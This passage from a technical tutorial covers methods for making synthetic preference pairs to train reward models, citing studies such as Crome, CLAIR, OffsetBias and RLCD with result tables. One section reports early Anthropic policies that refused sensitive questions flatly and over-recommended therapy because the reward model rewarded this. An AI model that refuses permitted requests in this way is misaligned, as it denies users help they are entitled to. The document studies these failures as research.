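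Bai and colleagues found such a gap in Anthropic's reward models. One test compared two responses to a question about how US presidential elections work. In the better response, the assistant admitted that it didn't know. The worse one was a fluent explanation that gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win. The reward models strongly preferred the fluent explanation. Anthropic's researchers had written it, whereas the training data contained only responses by models. They suggest that this is why the reward models did so badly on it.

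### Corrupting a good response mechanically

The cheapest method is to have a program damage a good response. Solway (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning*, used five kinds of damage to train a reward model for summaries. Applied to "Why is the sky blue?", they might give:

| Corruption | Example |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | "lamp seven of crust until" |
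| A response to another prompt | "Paris is the capital of France." |
| Shuffled words | "light more air blue scatter molecules" |
| A correct start, then repetition | "Air scatters blue light more than red, more than red, more than red" |
| A copy of the input | "Why is the sky blue?" |

Solway trained the reward model on individual summaries rather than pairs. Using a squared loss, the model learned to predict 1 for every token of a good summary and 0 for every token of a corrupted one. Solway then used this reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to summarize conversations and news articles.

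Reinforcement learning raised an automatic quality score from 0.57 to 0.58 for conversations and from 0.37 to 0.48 for news, compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the good summaries. The ordinary model's main faults were repetition and excessive length. When Solway cut off its output at the first line break, its scores rose to 0.58 and 0.49, and the advantage of reinforcement learning disappeared. The reinforcement-learning setup also included a separate penalty for extra length, so the corrupted examples may not account for all of the improvement.

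Corruption is most useful when it imitates mistakes that the policy makes. Solway included repetition and copying because fine-tuned models often fail in these ways. Random tokens and shuffled words are of little use, for the same reasons as incoherent samples from a high temperature. A reward model may also give low scores to broken text without having been trained on any. NVIDIA's researchers found that theirs usually did so for responses that broke off in the middle of their reasoning. A developer can check whether a reward model already does this by testing it on a few dozen broken responses before making thousands of pairs.

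Using a response to another prompt has the added benefit that the response itself can be excellent. *RRM* (2024) adds comparisons with random responses from other prompts to stop reward models from rewarding features unrelated to the prompt. This method improved both the reward model's accuracy and the policies trained against it. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that the approach is effective.

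The earlier example of "Great question!" shows why. When the phrase appeared in 60% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses, it was worth log 6, or 1.79 points. Suppose the developer adds an equal number of pairs whose rejected responses are chosen responses from other prompts. In the new pairs, 60% of the responses on both sides have the phrase. Out of 200 pairs in the combined data, 72 have it only in the chosen response and 32 only in the rejected one, so its value falls to log(72/32), or 0.81 points. The new pairs make the model rely less on the phrase, but they don't train it to judge explanations of the sky, so they cannot replace pairs with wrong answers to the same prompt. Wrong answers to the same prompt also worked better in Jin and colleagues' experiments.

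### Asking for a low-scoring answer

A developer can ask a language model to write a poor response. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) put a short instruction before each prompt. To get the chosen response, they asked for an answer that deserved 10 out of 10. To get the rejected response, they asked for a "good response" with a lower score, such as 3. If the prompt asks why the sky is blue, a model might explain scattering in full when asked for a 10 and write "It is blue because of the air" when asked for a 3.

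The researchers did this because small models are bad at rating responses. When they asked Mistral 7B to rate responses from 1 to 5, it gave about 80% of them a 4. But when they asked the same kind of model to write a response that deserved a particular score, requests for higher scores produced better responses on average, according to a separate reward model.

The requested score also lets the developer control how hard the pairs are. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for three rounds with a relative of DPO. They either requested a score of 3 for the rejected response every time or raised the score in each round. These are the length-corrected win rates:

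| Round | Score fixed at 3 | Rising score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| 2 | 22.8% | 24.2% |
| 3 | 23.7% | 25.9% |

The paper's tables give the requested scores as 3, 5 and 7, but its description of the method gives them as 3, 5 and 9. The final difference of 2.2 points is not far above the noise on a test of 805 prompts, though it fits the pattern that easy pairs soon stop helping.

### Opposite instructions for the two responses

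Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, used a similar method to train a separate reward model. Their procedure was:

1. Write two versions of each prompt that differ in one short description, such as "helpful response" and "unhelpful response", placed just before the model's answer.
2. Sample one response to each version.
3. Label the response to the positive version as better, without a judge.
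4. Train the reward model on the original prompt with these two responses, then use it for reinforcement learning.

With "unhelpful response" in the prompt, a model might answer the question about the sky with "Why do you care? Look it up." The two versions of the prompt should differ as much as possible in the quality the developer wants to teach but otherwise be as similar as possible. Yang and colleagues therefore kept the wording of the two prompts nearly identical, which they thought often mattered more than a strong contrast between the instructions.

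The log-ratio result explains the advice. The ideal reward model scores a response by how much more likely it is under the positive instruction than under the negative one. Since the two instructions produce equally many responses, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x, \text{positive})}{p(y \mid x, \text{negative})} = \log\frac{P(\text{positive} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{negative} \mid x, y)}.$$

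The score is therefore the log-odds that the response came from the positive instruction. If the negative instruction also makes responses shorter or ruder, the reward model learns to penalize brevity or rudeness along with unhelpfulness.

Yang and colleagues compared this method with a common alternative, in which a model answers the same prompt twice and a model of the same size judges which answer is better. They used LLaMA models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to produce the data, and tested the resulting reward models on 2,000 pairs labelled by people:

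| Model and method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, same prompt and a judge | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| 7B, opposite instructions | 52.4% | 64.4% |
| 30B, same prompt and a judge | 45.7% | 66.2% |
| 30B, opposite instructions | 55.9% | 66.7% |

Opposite instructions did better in every comparison, but 52.4% and 55.9% are only slightly better than guessing. Their advantage also shrank when a larger model produced the data. GPT-4 preferred the policies from opposite instructions in 71% to 85% of comparisons when the 7B model had produced the data, but in only 36% to 60% when the 30B model had. With the 30B data, human raters judged the policies about equal or slightly preferred those from opposite instructions.

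Another experiment kept the responses from opposite instructions but had the model relabel them by judging each pair. With the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the policies trained on the original labels in 76% to 89% of comparisons. With the 30B model, this fell to between 36% and 55%, which made judging a reasonable alternative. Yang and colleagues describe their method as giving up some difficult pairs in return for more accurate labels. That made sense with the weak judges of 2023, but current judges are far better. Developers can now use opposite instructions to create a difference between responses and a judge to confirm it.

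*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) adds a check of this kind by scoring the responses before using them for DPO-type training. It does this because a model may misunderstand an instruction or happen to write a better response to the negative instruction than to the positive one.

### Answering a slightly different question

A correct response can still be poor if it answers the wrong question. For example, an accurate explanation of why the sky is red at sunset is a poor response to someone who asked why it is blue. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) uses this idea to train a judge model. A language model changes the user's question, then answers the changed question as well as it can, and that answer becomes the rejected response to the original question.

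Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, added a difference in ability. They suspected that judges favour the style of GPT-4 because GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred responses in existing datasets. Their off-topic method reverses the roles:

1. GPT-4 writes a question that resembles the original but needs a different answer.
2. GPT-4 checks that the two questions really differ.
3. GPT-4 answers the changed question, which gives the rejected response.
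4. A weaker model, GPT-3.5, answers the original question, which gives the chosen response. Sometimes an existing reference answer takes its place.

If the prompt asks why the sky is blue, the rejected response might be a detailed, elegant account of sunsets, and the chosen response a plain statement that air scatters blue light more than red. Both mention scattering, and the better-written one doesn't answer the question, so a reward model can't rank the pair correctly by keywords or writing quality.

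Their other method is to ask GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus to write a convincing response with a certain type of error, such as a wrong fact, a missing part or irrelevant material. The prompt includes an example, a description of the kookaburra that is accurate except for the claim that the bird is native to Korea. GPT-4 then checks that the response is actually wrong. Park and colleagues had first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that would exploit a particular bias, but could not get answers of the right difficulty.

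They also discarded any pair that two existing judge models both ranked correctly. This filter and the quality checks removed about 60% of the pairs, leaving 3,062 off-topic pairs and 5,442 with errors.

To test the data on a reward model, they started with an existing 8-billion-parameter one. They trained another on part of its original data plus the new pairs, and then merged the weights of the two models. These are the results on RewardBench:

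| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Difficult chat | 65.1% | 80.7% |
| Safety | 87.8% | 89.0% |
| Reasoning | 86.4% | 90.6% |
| Average | 85.8% | 89.8% |

The gain on difficult chat is large, but that category resembles the training data. Most of the category's pairs come from LLMBar, a benchmark of misleading responses, and Park and colleagues adapted their off-topic method from the method used to build part of LLMBar. The gain on reasoning is better evidence of a general improvement, though merging the two models may have contributed to that gain.

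Tests on a judge model, which reads both responses and names the better one, show what each kind of pair contributed:

| Training data | LLMBar | Alignment test | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of pair | 81.4% | 88.7% | 80.5% |
| Without off-topic pairs | 67.2% | 88.5% | 80.1% |
| Without pairs with errors | 77.6% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The off-topic pairs helped almost only on LLMBar. The pairs with errors helped less there but improved results on all three tests, so the reward model seems to have learned something more general from them.

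### Too much of the opposite bias

Park and colleagues warn that their data may introduce the opposite bias, and they recommend that developers use it only alongside other preference data. If every polished response in a dataset is rejected, the reward model that best fits the dataset penalizes polish.

The right number of pairs to add depends on the bias in the existing data. Suppose that in 10,000 ordinary pairs, only the chosen response is polished in 4,800 and only the rejected one in 800. Adding 4,000 pairs in which only the rejected response is polished makes polish useless for predicting the label. Adding 8,000 gives plain responses an advantage of log(8,800/4,800), or 0.61 points. The judge model in the tests above was trained on 268,000 other pairs, so the added ones made up only about 3% of the total.

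The reward model's results on a small test of six biases were mixed. With the new data, it correctly ranked 14 of the 17 pairs testing length bias, up from 7. But it correctly ranked only 7 of the 12 pairs where the worse response contains familiar knowledge that does not fit the request, down from 11. An example of such knowledge is the usual meaning of an idiom when the user wanted something else. There are too few pairs for firm conclusions about any one bias, but the results are a reason to test for several biases after correcting one.

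### NVIDIA's version

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used off-topic responses in the training data for a 72-billion-parameter reward model at NVIDIA. Of the 82,000 pairs in the data, about 46,000 came from two public datasets with human labels, so NVIDIA generated roughly 36,000 itself.

Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each prompt so that it was slightly off topic. A newer version, DeepSeek-V3-0324, answered the rewritten prompt to produce the rejected response. DeepSeek-V3 answered the original prompt to produce the chosen response. The researchers consider it crucial that the rejected response comes from the newer, stronger model, because the pairs would otherwise be too easy for the reward model. They chose these two models after trying several combinations, and checked the rewritten prompts by hand and with a model as judge.

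The reward model scored 95.2% on RewardBench overall and 89.7% on difficult chat. Wang and colleagues do not report its score without the generated pairs, so these results do not show how much the pairs helped. Some of the performance came from the model's size, since a 7-billion-parameter version trained in the same way scored 92.0% overall. Style also influenced the smaller models more, which suggests that they would benefit more from pairs in which the polished response is worse.

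Wang and colleagues also asked strong models directly for subtly wrong answers, but they say this was unsuccessful and give no details. Park and colleagues had better results with a similar request, possibly because they specified the type of error, included a worked example, and discarded most of what they generated. A model told to be subtly wrong has to make a mistake that is both real and hard to see, whereas a model given an off-topic prompt only has to write a good answer, as it was trained to do.

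### Pairs that are too easy, and labels that are wrong

Before training, the developer can check whether degraded pairs are too easy by running an existing reward model on them. If it already ranks 99% of the pairs correctly, it has almost nothing to learn from them.

Discarding the easy pairs can raise the share of wrong labels, because the filter keeps mislabelled pairs. Suppose the degraded response is actually better in 50 of 1,000 pairs. Two judges correctly rank 760 of the other 950 pairs, and the filter removes those. But it keeps all 50 mislabelled pairs, because a judge that ranks their responses correctly disagrees with the label. The share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 21% (50 out of 240). The developer should therefore verify that each degraded response is worse before filtering for difficulty, as Park and colleagues did.

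Several recent projects include such a check. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for producing training data, drops DPO pairs whose rejected response scores too high. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has a model rewrite a response so that it has a given fault, then grade the result 0, 0.5 or 1 on every item of a checklist, because the rewritten response may still pass some items. For example, an answer that gives the wrong cause for the sky's colour may still be well organized and easy to read, and a label based only on the instruction to add the fault would treat those qualities as faults too.

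Even hard, correctly labelled pairs may not prepare a model for natural mistakes. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), models trained on reasoning with inserted errors learned to recognize such errors, but did much worse on errors a model had made itself, even though the two kinds were closely similar. The study trained models to correct their own reasoning, so it is only indirect evidence about reward models, but it is still a good reason to keep a test set of real mistakes. *OSReward* (2026) describes one way to gather real mistakes for a reward model that judges computer use, which is to deliberately collect many failed attempts and remove those blocked by something trivial.

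### Traces of the instruction

A model told to write well or badly often reveals the instruction in its response. Xu and colleagues found phrases such as "Okay, here is a 10-score answer" in their chosen responses and used a program to discard the responses that contained them. Otherwise, a reward model could learn to recognize these phrases instead of judging the quality of the response.

A program can find known phrases, but it will miss subtler signs, such as a slightly sarcastic tone in every poor answer. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checked a benchmark with synthetic pairs in two ways. It measured how many words the two responses in a pair shared, and it paraphrased the responses to see whether reward models still preferred the same ones. The models did, so their preferences did not depend on exact phrasing. The paraphrasing test also works on training pairs. If accuracy on held-out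 pairs drops sharply after paraphrasing, the reward model has probably been relying on traces in the wording.

An even simpler test for off-topic pairs is to train a small classifier on the responses without the prompts. An answer about sunsets is off topic only if the question was about something else, so if the classifier still identifies the rejected responses 80% of the time, it must be using style or some other trace of how they were written.

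*Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) suggests that if a response appears only as the rejected one, a model may learn that it is bad in itself, even though it may be a good response to a related prompt. The method therefore adds a reverse pair for the related prompt. For "Why is the sky blue?", the scattering answer is chosen over the sunset answer, and for "Why is the sky red at sunset?", the preference is reversed.

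Each response is now chosen in one pair and rejected in the other, so polish, length and traces of an instruction can't by themselves predict which response is chosen. The reward model can rank both pairs correctly only by using the prompt. The method was designed for DPO, but this argument depends only on the pairs and should apply to a separate reward model too.

### Bad against good, but not good against excellent

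A dataset that pairs acceptable responses with terrible ones contains no information about which acceptable response is best. Anthropic had this problem with its harmlessness data in 2022. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery. At each turn, the workers saw two responses and picked the more harmful one to continue the conversation. This produced about 44,000 comparisons. The procedure steered the data towards bad responses much as instructing the models to respond badly would have, although nobody had done so.

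The reward model learned what to avoid, so a flat "I can't answer that" was enough for a very good score. The training data contained little information about what a better response would be. Early policies gave the same exaggerated replies to every remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were at the upper end of the range in the training data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from.

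Bai and colleagues wanted a model closer to a "hostage negotiator", one that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it. Their data contained almost no examples of this after the first turn of a conversation. They partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and recommended that others have workers choose the best response instead of the worst.

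*Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows mathematically that accuracy among the best responses matters more than accuracy among the worst, and concludes that over-optimization comes mainly from errors in the high-scoring range. For example, suppose a developer uses a reward model to pick the best of 16 sampled responses. If the model reverses the order of the worst tenth of all possible responses, it still picks the best of the 16 unless all of them fall in that tenth, which practically never happens. If it reverses the order of the top tenth, it picks the wrong response whenever at least two of the 16 fall there, which happens 49% of the time. Deliberately poor responses mostly improve accuracy at the lower end, so a developer also needs pairs in which both responses are good.

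### Text that appears only as a bad example

Poor responses sometimes contain text that a policy should never write, such as a leaked password or a working attack on a computer system. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested whether a language model can learn to write such text when it appears only in rejected responses.

Roger used DPO to make Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, prefer random passwords to a fixed set of 2,560 "negative" ones whenever the prompt contained the word "regular". He then trained it to produce 95% of the negative passwords when the prompt contained the word "reverse". The other 5% never appeared as a desired output. Even so, when the prompt contained "reverse", the probability of their tokens averaged about 4.3%, which is 13% higher than the 3.8% expected by chance.

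The effect is small and appeared only in some of the Pythia models. To get it, Roger had to use the two prompt words and freeze half of the network during part of the training. The experiment is also about training a policy. A reward model does not write text, and a policy trained against its scores does not see the rejected responses. The risk arises when a developer reuses the same pairs for DPO, so invented passwords are safer to include in the pairs than real ones.

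## Editing one quality of a response at a time

A response written badly on purpose usually differs from a good one in several ways at once. A developer can narrow the difference by taking an existing response and changing one quality while leaving the rest alone. For the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", such a pair might be:

- Chosen: "Air molecules scatter blue light much more strongly than red, so blue light reaches your eye from every part of the sky."
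- Rejected: "Ocean water reflects blue light much more strongly than red, so blue light reaches your eye from every part of the sky."

The two responses have the same length, tone and format, so only the difference between their explanations can account for the label. Editing creates such pairs. Another way to get them is to select pairs of existing responses with a high ratio of reward difference to text difference.

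These edits add evidence about correctness but don't weaken a shortcut already in the data. In the earlier example, "Great question!" was worth 1.79 points because it appeared only in the chosen response in 48 of 100 pairs and only in the rejected one in 8. An edited pair has the phrase in both responses or in neither, so those counts and the phrase's value stay the same. To lower its value, the developer needs pairs in which only one response has the phrase and that response is chosen no more often than the other.

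### Crome, step by step

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues combined both kinds of pair in a method called Crome (*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, 2025). They started with about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the new responses.

1. **List the attributes.** Gemini reads the question and both responses, and names five attributes that should determine the quality of an answer. For a request for a table of two causes of global warming, these were accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. It also lists what would raise or lower each one.
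2. **Edit one attribute.** Gemini makes the chosen response much worse on one attribute, or the rejected response much better, with instructions to preserve everything else. The better version is the chosen response in the new pair. Five attributes and two responses give ten new pairs for each original one.
3. **Check the edit.** A model compares the two versions and passes the edit only if the target attribute changed a lot and nothing else did.
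4. **Add ties.** Two responses to one question, original or edited, go under an unrelated question with the label "tie", since neither answers it.
5. **Filter.** A reward model trained on the original pairs scores the new ones. An edited pair stays only if this model gives the labelled winner a probability below 80%, and a tie stays only if the model gives one side more than 70%.
6. **Train.** The final dataset is about 3.5 times as large as the original.

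The loss for a tie with margin Δ is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \text{sigmoid}(\Delta) + \log \text{sigmoid}(-\Delta)\right].$$

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at log 2 or 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 at a margin of 2. It counts a tie as half a win for each response. If the developer reuses the 100 pairs above as ties, only one response has the phrase in 56 of them, which adds 28 wins and 28 losses for the phrase. The totals become 76 wins and 36 losses, and the value of the phrase falls from 1.79 to log(76/36), or 0.75.

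This calculation assumes that the phrase has the same value under every prompt. But a large network could learn to ignore the phrase only in off-topic responses. Srivastava and colleagues say these ties teach the reward model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. A policy that stays on topic could then still get a higher reward by using bullet points.

They also tried ties that stay on topic. One kind pairs a response with its paraphrase, and another rewrites the rejected response to match the chosen one in content but not in style. Adding any kind of tie gave better results than using edited pairs alone. Ties under unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. Ties with matched content did best on reWordBench, which fits the concern about ties that are always off topic. reWordBench makes harmless changes to RewardBench's pairs, such as paraphrases and extra punctuation.

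### What Crome gained

The largest gains in the paper come from models that read both responses and name the better one. For reward models that score one response at a time, average accuracy on RewardBench was:

| Base model | Original pairs | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

RRM, which adds responses taken from other prompts, is the fairer baseline because its training set is about as large as Crome's. For the 9-billion-parameter model, most of Crome's advantage over RRM was in safety, where its accuracy was 84.1%, compared with 73.1% for RRM. On difficult chat, Crome was less accurate than RRM (65.8% versus 69.2%).

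The same model scored 69.8% on reWordBench, compared with 65.7% for RRM and 61.5% for the model trained on the original pairs alone. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, which resemble the training data, it did slightly worse than the original-pairs model (74.0% against 74.6%). A developer who tests only on pairs like these could therefore miss the benefit.

The results also depend on how strong the editing model is. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the open model Gemma 3 27B, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points for reward models that compare two responses.

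They also used those comparison models for best-of-*n* sampling. A Gemma 2 9B chat model answered 2,985 prompts, each method picked its favourite of *n* responses, and GPT-4 compared the picks. These are the results against a model trained on the original pairs:

| *n* | Crome's pick better | Baseline's pick better | Tie | Crome's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
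| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

The results against RRM are almost identical. Crome's win rate rises with *n* only because there are fewer ties. When GPT-4 didn't declare a tie, it chose Crome's pick about two times in three at every *n*. The researchers had also told GPT-4 to prioritise content over style, which is what Crome trains for.

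On harmful prompts, picking from more responses made the results worse with every method, but less so with Crome than with the baseline. As the number of responses increased from 2 to 32, the share of successful attacks rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the baseline and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome.

### Improving a response instead of damaging it

If the policy writes the ocean answer above, a stronger model can correct three words to produce the same pair. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach CLAIR. The policy's response is always the rejected one, and a stronger model's revision of it is the chosen one. The revision should improve clarity, correctness and engagement with as few changes as possible.

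The researchers tested CLAIR by training the policy directly on the response pairs, without a separate reward model. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, and GPT-4 Turbo revised its responses to 32,000 prompts. In a control dataset, GPT-4 Turbo answered each prompt from scratch, and that answer was always the chosen response. The chosen responses in both datasets therefore came from the stronger model, but only CLAIR's were edits of the policy's own responses.

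The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over 18 checkpoints on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers. APO-zero, the paper's own loss, explicitly raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones, while DPO only widens the gap between the two probabilities.

| Training pairs | DPO, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
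|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | −1.7 | +2.8 | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Two policy responses, judged | +0.6 | +2.7 | 0.0 | +2.2 |
| Stronger model from scratch | −6.9 | −4.4 | −2.7 | −12.0 |

Revisions did far better than answers from scratch in all four columns, which is good evidence that unrelated differences between responses do harm. The evidence against judging two of the policy's own responses is weaker, because CLAIR clearly beat those pairs with APO-zero, but with DPO it did worse than them on one version of the test and matched them on the other.

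The revisions were also larger than the method's name suggests. On average, turning one response in a CLAIR pair into the other took about 1,100 single-character changes. The two responses shared 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 39% for two ordinary samples from the policy.

### Fixing the label first

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an older method from Google, chooses the label before generating the second response. It samples one response, decides whether the next should be better or worse, and then prompts a language model to rewrite the first accordingly. The prompt lists several aspects, such as helpfulness, relevance and completeness. To make a summary worse, the model might drop one important point and misstate another. The resulting pairs are more varied than Crome's, but they don't show the reward model which change caused the label.

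Shen and colleagues justify the method by comparing the errors an AI judge makes in labelling with the error from a shift in the response distribution. Suppose only 1% of careful readers would prefer a certain response, and an AI judge reverses the right label 10% of the time. The judge will then prefer that response in 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 10.8% of cases, nearly 11 times as often as it should. Choosing the label before generating the second response avoids this error. The second response then no longer comes from the distribution the policy would normally sample from, but the method is still worthwhile if that shift is small.

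RMBoost's derivation treats the requested label as correct, which makes the argument look tidier than it is. If the second response had the same distribution as an ordinary sample whichever label was requested, the request would have no effect and the label would be random, so the request has to shift the distribution somewhat. In the paper's experiments on question answering, general instructions and summaries, RMBoost gave more accurate reward models than AI judging or opposite instructions, with four base models.

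### Does an edit change only what was asked?

All these methods rely on the editing model to change only the requested quality. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed how this can fail in a simple case. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. In one example, the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which could be mistaken for the effect of removing the opening vowel.

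The solution is to edit twice. When GPT-4o rewrote that review to begin with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6. Both rewritten versions lacked typos, so comparing them correctly showed that the opening letter had no effect. This method works if the editor makes the same kinds of unrequested changes in both directions and the effect of those changes simply adds to the rest of the score.

The worked example in Crome's appendix shows similar drift. When asked to make the table about global warming less accurate, Gemini did so by changing the explanation of greenhouse gases to say that they "make the sky brighter". But it also added that the two causes in the table were really the same thing, so the answer contradicts itself and is less clear. When asked to reduce clarity, it deleted the explanation of how the gases trap heat and an example about forests, which makes the answer less complete.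 When asked to make the rejected table more accurate, it made the table longer.

The checking model passed all three edits. Of the ten edits in the example, it failed only one, an attempt to make the rejected response more concise. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly isolating an attribute is difficult. They prove that the number of irrelevant features hardly affects how much data the method needs. The proof assumes that editing a relevant attribute never changes an irrelevant one, but in practice a more complete answer is usually longer.

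### Checking the edits

A yes-or-no question about whether anything else changed is evidently too weak a check. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead has two judge models rate each edit from 1 to 10 on whether it adds or removes the target feature and preserves everything else. Its editing method checks whether the feature applies to the response and finds the relevant passage before rewriting anything. One of the two judges, GPT-5-mini, also writes the edits, so a developer who copies this design should replace that judge with a different model.

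A reasonable check on a sample of 200 edits has three parts:

1. Have a judge score both versions on every attribute, without knowing which one the editor was supposed to change. If accuracy falls by 3 points and clarity by 2, the edit was not isolated.
2. Use a program to compare length, formatting and the share of words in common. If upgraded responses are 30% longer on average, the pairs teach the reward model to prefer length.
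3. Edit each response back and score the result with an existing reward model. If these scores differ on average from those of the originals, the editor is changing something else that affects the reward.

Editing back is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

### The editor's own style

Even an edit that changes little besides the intended quality can carry traces of the model that made it, such as a phrase it often uses or unusually tidy punctuation. In a CLAIR pair, the response edited by GPT-4 Turbo is always labelled as the preferred one, so a separate reward model trained on such pairs could get every label right by recognizing GPT-4 Turbo's style.

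Crome starts with a balance between edited responses that are preferred because Gemini improved them and edited responses that are rejected because Gemini damaged them. Filtering can upset this balance. If 30,000 upgraded pairs remain but only 10,000 degraded ones, and the reward model can detect Gemini's style, it will score responses in that style log 3, or 1.10 points, higher. The developer should therefore count both kinds of pair after filtering and even out the numbers.

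Editing twice may help here as well. The developer can edit a response, edit the result back, and pair the two edited versions so that both contain the editor's habits. Reber and colleagues used such pairs only to measure reward models, and nobody has compared them with ordinary edits for training. Srivastava and colleagues suggest restoring a damaged response and labelling the result a tie with the original. This trains the reward model to ignore whatever the editor added, but the label is wrong if the restoration is incomplete.

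### Aiming at the reward model's current mistakes

Crome uses the existing reward model only to discard easy pairs. REFORM uses it to search for mistakes. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, first train a policy on reversed labels, so that it prefers bad responses. To write a bad response that the reward model likes, they take this policy's most likely next tokens and pick the one that maximizes

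$$r(x, y_{\text{so far}}, \text{token}) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{bad}}(\text{token} \mid x, y_{\text{so far}}),$$

where *r* is the reward model's score for the unfinished response and α controls how much fluency counts. If the reward model overrates "Great question!", the search may well produce a false explanation that opens with it. A mirror-image search uses a well-behaved policy to find good responses with low scores.

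Pathmanathan and Huang did this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently. They kept a new bad response if it outscored the original chosen one, and a new good response if it scored below the original rejected one. On Anthropic's data, this increased the dataset from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs, while RRM used 340,296.

The retrained reward models performed better on average when test responses contained padding, repetition or misspelled harmful words, but slightly worse with capitalized ones. Accuracy on unchanged pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second safety dataset. With 512 test pairs, both drops could be noise.

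Each response gets its label from the policy that wrote it, so the label can be wrong. Steering a bad policy towards high scores can also produce a response that really is good, and the filter will keep it because its score contradicts its label. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that people could label the new pairs, which seems well worth paying for when there are only about 4,000.

*DynaCF* uses its style-neutralizing edits of the chosen response only to decide how much each existing pair should count. The edits follow fixed rules, and a program rejects an edit if too few words survive (the minimum overlap is 55% for chat, 75% for code and 85% for mathematics) or if any number disappears from code or mathematics. During training, the current reward model scores the edited versions, and the original pair gets the weight

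$$\max(0.1,\ 1 - s),$$

where *s* is the average change in the margin plus a penalty for any edits that reverse the preference. If deleting "Great question!" changes the margin by 1.79, the pair keeps only a tenth of its normal weight. If the change is 0.3 and the preference stays the same, it keeps 70%.

The accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to separate substance from style, rose from 69.0% to 73.1% overall and from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hardest pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 2.0 points overall. Training took about 12% more computation.

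Calculating the weights only once, before training, lowered RM-Bench accuracy to 66.4%, below that of ordinary training. An untrained reward model hasn't learned any shortcuts yet, so the way its scores change after the edits doesn't show which pairs will cause problems later.

Adding the edited pairs to the training data also lowered the average over three benchmarks, from 74.9 to between 73.8 and 74.4. This doesn't contradict Crome's results, because the edited pairs compared a plainer version of the chosen response with the same rejected one. They added no new information about quality, and some edits may have removed something useful.

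### What near-copies leave out

A reward model trained only on edited pairs would learn which changes are bad but not how bad they are relative to one another. Suppose one scoring function gives 3 points for correctness and 1 for clarity, and another gives 1 for correctness and 3 for clarity. Both rank every pair correctly if its responses differ in only one of these qualities. But the first scores a muddled, correct explanation of the sky's colour above a clear, false one, and the second does the reverse. Only pairs that differ in both qualities can distinguish the two functions, and ordinary samples provide plenty of them. Crome keeps all of its original pairs, which is probably essential.

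Features that never vary within a pair cause a similar problem. If the two responses in each pair are always the same length, the score for a much longer response depends on how the network extrapolates, and a policy under optimization may learn that longer responses score higher. Near-copies also tend to produce small updates, the problem that Xie and colleagues found with subtle pairs.

Testing can reveal a reward model that is accurate on held-out edited pairs but performs poorly on pairs of independently sampled responses. Training on more edits of the same kind won't fix this, but training on judged pairs of ordinary samples should.

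## Combining the sources and checking the reward model

Most projects use pairs from several sources, so developers must decide how many to take from each. The best controlled evidence on mixtures comes from work on DPO.

### What an even mix did

Li and Khashabi compared on-policy and off-policy pairs while keeping everything else the same. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback's pool of models. The on-policy pairs came from the model they were about to train, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. One reward model labelled both kinds. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model, the better source depended on the type of prompt:

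| Prompts | Win rate with on-policy pairs, relative to off-policy |
|---|---|
| Coding | +7.0 points |
| Mathematics | +5.7 points |
| Creative writing | −2.9 points |
| Personal recommendations | −3.3 points |

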